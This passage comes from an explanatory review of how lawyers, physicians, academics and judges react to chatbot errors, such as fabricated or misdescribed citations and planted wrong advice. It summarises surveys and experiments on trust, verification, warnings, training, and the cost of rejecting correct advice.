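The newer models also cited more cases per document. This matters because a single invented case can be enough to get a lawyer sanctioned. If each citation has the same independent chance *f* of being fabricated, a document with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

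1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a brief with ten citations, this gives about 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. With fifteen citations, the GPT-5.1 figure rises to 64%.

GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions. Half of the cases it named had been cited more than 500 times by other courts, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105 citations. Lesser-known cases may suit an argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise them, so she has to look up more of them.

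Liu and colleagues conclude that neither better models nor sanctions have solved the problem. But they did not test any model released in 2026, so their results don't contradict Charlotin's explanation for the decline this year. And because they tested only free versions of ChatGPT, the rates may not apply to the legal research tools that many lawyers use.

Lawyers may also be exchanging one kind of error for another. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, someone had cited a real source for a claim it does not support. The paper also tested how readily current models make this mistake, using 5,314 passages from American court decisions that each cited a case. Models had to choose from a list what the cited case had decided. For 1,670 passages, the list omitted the correct answer, so the right choice was "none of these". Six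 low-cost models, including recent ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, picked a wrong decision in between 38% and 86% of those passages.

A lawyer who learned from *Mata* only to check that each case exists would catch fabricated cases but not this kind of error.

### What courts and law schools have changed

Institutions have responded more visibly than individual lawyers. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address fabricated output. The state's bar association has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their sources exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing vouch that its citations, quotations and accounts of earlier decisions are not fabricated.

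These rules specify which parts of a chatbot's output lawyers should check, and the Texas proposal covers misdescribed decisions as well as invented ones. Hicks notes that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now restrict the tool itself instead, barring AI for most coursework. Students who never use a chatbot in class get no practice at judging its answers, and nearly all of them will be using one in their first summer job. A school may still have good reasons for a ban that are unrelated to accuracy, such as making students learn to write.

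### Do worry and use rise together?

Academics have become more worried about chatbots but also use them more, according to two surveys of researchers by the publisher Wiley. This suggests that publicised fabrications have not simply frightened them away. Wilkins (2025) summarises both surveys in *The More Scientists Work With AI, the Less They Trust It*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
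| Use AI | 45% | 62% |

Worry about security and privacy rose by 11 points over the same period. Researchers thought AI already surpassed people in more than half of the uses they were asked about in 2024, but in less than a third in 2025.

If the two percentages for 2025 describe the same respondents, at least 26% of them both used AI and worried about hallucinations (64 + 62 − 100 = 26). In 2024, the two groups may not have overlapped at all. We can't tell how many of the worried users were new to AI and how many had been using it for years.

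Wiley's survey results don't show that working with AI makes scientists trust it less, although the title of Wilkins's article suggests this. The results describe researchers as a whole and don't track how each person's trust changed as they used AI more. In the 2024 survey at an American university, heavier users trusted AI more. Wilkins also doesn't say whether Wiley recruited respondents the same way and used the same wording both times, and a change in either could account for part of the difference between the two surveys.

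We also can't attribute the rise in worry to any one event. Both surveys took place after *Mata*, and researchers could easily have come across invented references in their own work. Above all, respondents reported whether they worried, not which answers they doubted. A researcher who has learned to check every citation but trust the grammar corrections might report worrying about hallucinations, and so might one who distrusts everything a chatbot writes.

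Lawyers also use generative AI despite their concerns about it. In the Law360 Pulse survey that Rodriguez cites, respondents said it made their work easier, but the vast majority were concerned about its imperfect grasp of legal ethics. The survey covers only one year, and the figures for summer associates measure use but not trust, so neither shows whether lawyers' opinions changed.

We know even less about change among doctors. In a 2024 survey, 97% of doctors said they vetted a chatbot's output, but they may always have done so. Medicine also lacks a widely known case of chatbot fabrication that would let us compare doctors before and after it.

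### How people say they reacted

From December 2024 to January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, asking them to describe the effect of fabrications in their own words. They recruited respondents through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students, so this was not a sample of professionals. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew what a hallucination was and 68% said they had come across one.

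| Effect on trust | Share |
|---|---|
| No change | 49% |
| Slightly lower | 20% |
| Much lower | 31% |

Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations do not make people mistrust chatbots in general, and that people instead adjust their trust to the situation. The first claim fits the answers fairly well. Nearly half of respondents reported no loss of trust, and only two said they had cut back on using chatbots as a supporting tool, though others had gone back to Google for information.

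There is weaker evidence that people calibrate their trust. Only 11% of respondents described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation, and 25% said they decided whether to check an answer based on what was at stake. These shares are probably too low, because the questions were open and people may not have mentioned everything they do. But even the 11% mostly described how much an error would matter to them, not how likely it was.

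"No change" is also hard to interpret. One respondent was already very sceptical, so a fabrication only confirmed what she expected. Others weren't sure whether they had ever seen one. One more error should lower the trust of someone who trusted the chatbot too much, but it should hardly affect someone whose trust was about right. The survey did not measure how well respondents' trust matched the chatbot's accuracy, so it can't show which of those who reported no change had trusted it too much.

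People's accounts of checking were also inconsistent. Thirty-eight percent said they always verified a chatbot's answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Some of those who said they always verified answers also said they relied on the chatbot's summaries without question. Academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues also often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them.

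A few respondents changed their minds while filling in the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that after seeing it, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. These two come closest to showing how a publicised fabrication affects people, because they were reacting to somebody else's example rather than an error they had come across themselves. But they wrote this within minutes of seeing the example, and there was no follow-up to find out whether their doubts lasted.

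*UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 people who design websites and apps, held after each had used chatbots to find a problem with Netflix's interface. Two said that news about hallucinations and outdated information had lowered their trust in AI from the start, to the point that they considered it unusable. More of them blamed something they had noticed themselves, such as the lack of sources. The tools included Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, so the interviews took place well before the paper came out.

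Some designers had not heard about hallucinations, or were not persuaded by what they had heard. In earlier workshops, Yoon and colleagues found that designers with at least six years' experience commonly questioned the chatbots' reliability and wanted to verify the answers. Some designers with less than three years' experience found the answers persuasive and trusted them highly. Others knew about hallucinations but found checking the answers a nuisance.

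One of the two designers who had been put off by the news was still willing to trust a prototype built by Yoon and colleagues, which compared each answer with company documents, web pages and other chatbots. She rated her trust in ordinary chatbots at 30% and in the prototype at 70%, and said she would still research the remaining 30% herself. The researchers did not measure whether the prototype's answers were more accurate, so she may have been responding to the sight of a checking feature rather than to better answers. Talking to the people who had built the prototype may also have influenced her rating.

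## Does professionals' reliance follow the accuracy of the answers?

What professionals tell an interviewer about chatbots may differ from what they do when they see a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues tested how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries responded to a chatbot's answers. Three were still in training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since finishing it.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, she first gave her own answer, then saw an answer from CORA, the researchers' retrieval-based tool, along with the passages it cited. She rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed her own. CORA wrote its answers with Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Nobody told the physicians that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

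Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians did better with CORA, and one did worse.

Physicians' reliance on CORA followed its accuracy to some extent. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time (AI reliance). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (self-reliance).

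### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

The averages hide a large difference between answers whose citations looked supportive to the physician and answers whose citations did not.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when CORA was right and she was wrong | Kept her answer when CORA was wrong and she was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
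| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer, they nearly always kept their own correct one. When they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases (65%), almost as often as they switched to a right answer they thought was supported (77%).

Physicians still had good reason to check the citations and to trust a supported answer more. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians were poorly protected against the few supported answers that were wrong.

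These citations only appeared to support the wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug for a pregnant woman with acne and cites a guideline that lists it as a standard acne treatment. The guideline is real and covers the right disease and drug, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe in pregnancy. A physician who opens it sees the drug listed for acne and becomes more confident in a dangerous answer. Professionals who learned from the fabrication scandals to look up every citation would make the same mistake. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a citation like this may be more dangerous than no citation.

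Lawyers can face the same problem. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a practitioner describes an opposing brief whose cases were real and whose citations checked out. But it also referred to a lawyer's declaration that did not exist and used arguments from a confidential memo to the client.

The evidence on misleading citations comes from only 48 decisions. The rate at which physicians resist a wrong answer could plausibly be 17% to 53% when they think the citations support it, and 79% to 100% when they don't. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its cause is less certain. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have read the passages generously. To establish the cause, researchers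 would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

The experiment also had no group that simply thought again or consulted a textbook, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from taking a second look.

### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested the effect of wrong advice more directly, in a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations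 for three of the six cases.

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the averages understate the errors' effect. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians who received flawed advice would have got about 62% of the other three right, compared with about 90% in the other group. They would then have diagnosed most of the cases with flawed advice correctly, which is far from blind obedience. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, notes that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, so some of the others may have avoided the errors by not reading them.

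The trial shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether those given wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience gives some protection against wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the product, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how any actual tool performs. *The Influence of Large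 Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of residents judging breast-imaging cases, also found that those further along in their training were less susceptible.

Physicians can sometimes improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software, which was not a chatbot, compared each patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It did well across 6,928 patient records but poorly on the complex cases in the experiment.

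Physicians who saw a single treatment recommended by software chose an optimal treatment, as judged by an expert panel, 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the software. Physicians without the software did so 47.1% of the time, though the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance.

In the sepsis task, physicians who saw the software's recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or poor. But when it was poor, they often chose a slightly different treatment, such as a little more or less fluid, and this was usually better. One physician wrote of spending more time on the patient because of the advice, as if somebody were watching. Dermatologists answering a multiple-choice question could not adjust a recommendation in this way,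 which may partly explain why they did worse when the advice was wrong. Much everyday use of chatbots is closer to the sepsis task, because a doctor can adjust a treatment plan and a lawyer can edit a draft.

Nine primary care physicians were similarly selective when they reviewed a language model's recommendations. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that they made very few harmful changes to their plans. One rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it.

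### Trials with law students

There seems to be no comparable trial in which researchers planted errors in a chatbot's answers to practising lawyers. The nearest experiments used law students.

For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a retrieval-based tool), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. According to AI World (2026), the work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as the work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. These counts include only the errors that students missed, not all the errors each tool produced, so we can't tell whether Vincent AI made fewer errors or the students caught more of them.

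Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial that four University of Minnesota law professors ran with about 100 students. One group used AI to summarise a legal rule from five sources, and its memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's. Both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the first group did better again. Everyone then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study.

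If a student replaces good analysis with a worse version from a chatbot, she is relying on it too much. However, part of the decline could come from grading, because some memos score highly partly by luck and would tend to score lower the second time even if nobody had changed them. No group revised without AI for comparison.

### What people learn from being told the answer

Physicians in the dermatology experiment never found out whether CORA had been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference such feedback makes. Their first three experiments involved 671 psychology students, not professionals. Each student answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then received a chatbot's advice on five of them. Most students discussed the questions with the chatbot,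 but some in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which was GPT-4.5 in the first experiment, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question that the student had got right and felt very sure of, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the students who talked to it.

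| Chatbot's record so far | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

When students weren't told the correct answers, they followed a chatbot that had given them four misleading answers at least as readily as one that had given them four correct ones. The difference between the two rates, 38% and 48%, could be due to chance. When students were told the correct answers, they clearly learned which chatbot to trust.

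But every student in the table who followed the chatbot accepted a wrong answer. Those who had learned that it was reliable were misled more often than those who had learned nothing about it (67% against 38%). Feedback taught the students how much to trust the chatbot in general, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's first citations and finds them all correct may become less careful in the same way.

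When the students already had a firm view, they could to some extent tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first two experiments, their first conversation was about a question they felt sure of, and when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure of, it was about as persuasive either way. This fits the doctors' claim that their own knowledge helps them filter a chatbot's answers, but it also suggests that this filtering fails where they most need help. The questions were deliberately tricky, though, and students working alone answered only about half of them correctly, so a specialist in her own field should do better.

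### Who finds out in time?

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory often comes late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never comes. All three professions get some quick feedback, but its speed depends more on the kind of answer than on the profession.

- A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists. Whether the chatbot's argument was any good may become clear only when a judge rules months later, and the ruling will also depend on the facts and the other side.
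- A dermatologist who orders a biopsy can have a diagnosis confirmed within days. A doctor who prescribes a treatment may never know whether the patient would have recovered without it.
- An academic can open a cited paper immediately, but may never discover that a chatbot's overview of a field left out an important debate.

Professionals therefore find out fastest about invented sources, the errors that the scandals made famous, and much more slowly about misread sources and bad advice. A professional could easily learn from experience that a chatbot's citations are now mostly genuine, and then also trust answers she has never been able to check.

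Immediate feedback doesn't always change behaviour either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised it would not happen again and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. The magazine also reports an experiment at the Wharton business school whose participants learned after each task whether they were right and earned cash for correct answers. The feedback and cash made people less likely to follow a faulty AI, but some still did.

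### What warnings do

Most chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. In Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 500 people recruited online read either such a notice or a more detailed set of messages about the risks of language models. Some of the messages were specific to health, and some explained why the models make mistakes. Everyone then read the same five prewritten conversations, in which a chatbot helped with problems such as diabetes and loneliness.

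The detailed messages moderately lowered people's stated trust in AI for health information. If one person were picked at random from those who had read them and another from the other group, the first would report less trust about 62% of the time. Messages about health lowered trust more than general ones did. But on average, people did not become more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

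The effect of the messages varied with how well participants did on two questions about AI. Those who did better were more confident about that decision if they had read the messages, while those who did worse lost more trust without gaining confidence. Among people who read only the short notice, those who understood the models least were the most trusting and the most confident, so a fall in their trust was probably an improvement.

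The study doesn't show whether anyone's judgement improved, because participants never had to separate right answers from wrong ones, and people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. It does show that a warning can lower trust without making people feel better able to decide when a chatbot is safe to use, as we would expect if the warning produced blanket distrust.

Warning people that a chatbot is weak at a particular task sometimes makes them check its answers more often. Scientific American describes a study at Boston University in which students checked ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources more often if they had read that such summaries are often inaccurate. A warning that ChatGPT struggles with complex mathematics had no significant effect on how often students checked its answers to mathematics problems. Some already trusted it with mathematics, and some said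 they had too little time to check.

### Errors that leave nothing to check

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice such omissions and other errors. They showed 800 online workers a moral judgement about a pictured situation, with step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4V. In some versions they removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Each person read one version and said whether it contained an error.

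| Reasoning | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

About 15% of people reported an error where there was none. An invented detail raised that share by 51 percentage points, and a missing step raised it by only 24. People also noticed fewer errors when the reasoning used confident language. AI models were also worse at spotting omissions than other errors, so asking a second chatbot to check the first may not help much.

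The participants were not professionals, and a missing step in a moral argument differs from a missing case in a brief. A lawyer who reads the argument carefully might notice the missing step, because the rest of the reasoning depends on it. But when a chatbot leaves out a recent contrary decision, the remaining text may still be coherent.

### Do training and required checks help?

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, and the flawed advice still misled them. Training therefore doesn't fully protect people from flawed advice, but it may still help. Untrained physicians might have done worse, which the trial couldn't test because everyone in it had taken the course.

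*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial, also in Pakistan, that did compare different kinds of training. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that JudgeGPT uses GPT-4 and retrieves passages from about 129,000 court rulings and laws.

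Judges who had learned to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who had taken only the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are more likely and harder to check. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance became more specific to the task, and this study shows more clearly than any other study of professionals that training can have this effect.

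It is less clear whether the judges made fewer mistakes. In a district with a typical number of trained judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. But people appeal for many reasons and may not notice that a judgment misdescribes an earlier case. The researchers did not plant errors to see whether the judges would catch them.

Courts have mostly chosen instead to require lawyers to check everything. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the New York courts' AI rules call for information nobody has, such as error rates and lists of tasks for which lawyers should not use AI. The rules require legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise their own tests. A lawyer who must check everything without knowing where errors are most likely will probably spread her effort badly.

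Careful checking is also hard to keep up. LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, reports on a University of Wollongong study that found "verification drift", in which users start out cautious and gradually come to trust the chatbot's polished answers. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

The dermatology experiment in effect tested required checking. Physicians could not give a final answer until they had rated every cited passage, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. They still accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to have support. They were asked whether the passage supported CORA. It might have been safer to ask whether the passage could be true and the answer still wrong, but nobody has tested that. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the software could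 flag weak search results and show whether a source proves an answer or only matches its topic.

Other changes to the display have not had the intended effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In the sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to think more independently if the software offered several options or only listed treatments to avoid. Physicians who saw only treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation (56.3%). Those who saw several options did so 47.9% of the time, and some physicians found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

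### The cost of refusing good advice

Most of these remedies aim to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but in the dermatology experiment, physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right ones. They rejected correct advice from CORA 61 times, and gave up a correct answer of their own when CORA was wrong only 17 times. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians using it were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better on average by copying every answer.

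Even a lack of supporting citations was a poor reason for physicians to prefer their own answer to CORA's. When a physician saw no supporting citations and only one of the two answers was right, it was CORA's in 50 cases and the physician's in 25.

This loss grows as chatbots improve. The table shows 100 disagreements in which either the physician or the chatbot is right, assuming that physicians switch and hold firm at the same rates as in the experiment. The middle row is close to the experiment.

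| Chatbot is right | Correct advice refused | Wrong advice followed | Physician ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 18 | 18 | 64 times |
| 78 times | 28 | 8 | 64 times |
| 95 times | 34 | 2 | 64 times |

The physician is right about 64 times in every row because her two rates are almost the same. When the chatbot is right in half of the disagreements, she does better using her own judgement than copying it. Once it is right in more than about 64 of them, she would do better to copy it. Physicians would probably come to trust a better chatbot more, so the actual loss from not copying it should grow more slowly than in the table. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although some do more harm than others.

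Other studies have had similar results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people and AI, in medicine and elsewhere. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians also diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

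Some doctors and investors conclude that AI should work alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that physicians who correct AI's work are likely to make the results worse once AI is consistently better than they are at a task. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal to AI or better. Physicians' changes to the sepsis software's advice were valuable in complex cases, where the software did worse than clinicians even though it was better on average.

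Suspicion also does more harm when an answer is hard to check. A lawyer who doubts a citation can open the case and read it in a few minutes, but a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis may have no quick way to test it. If she dismisses it, her patient goes without the right treatment.
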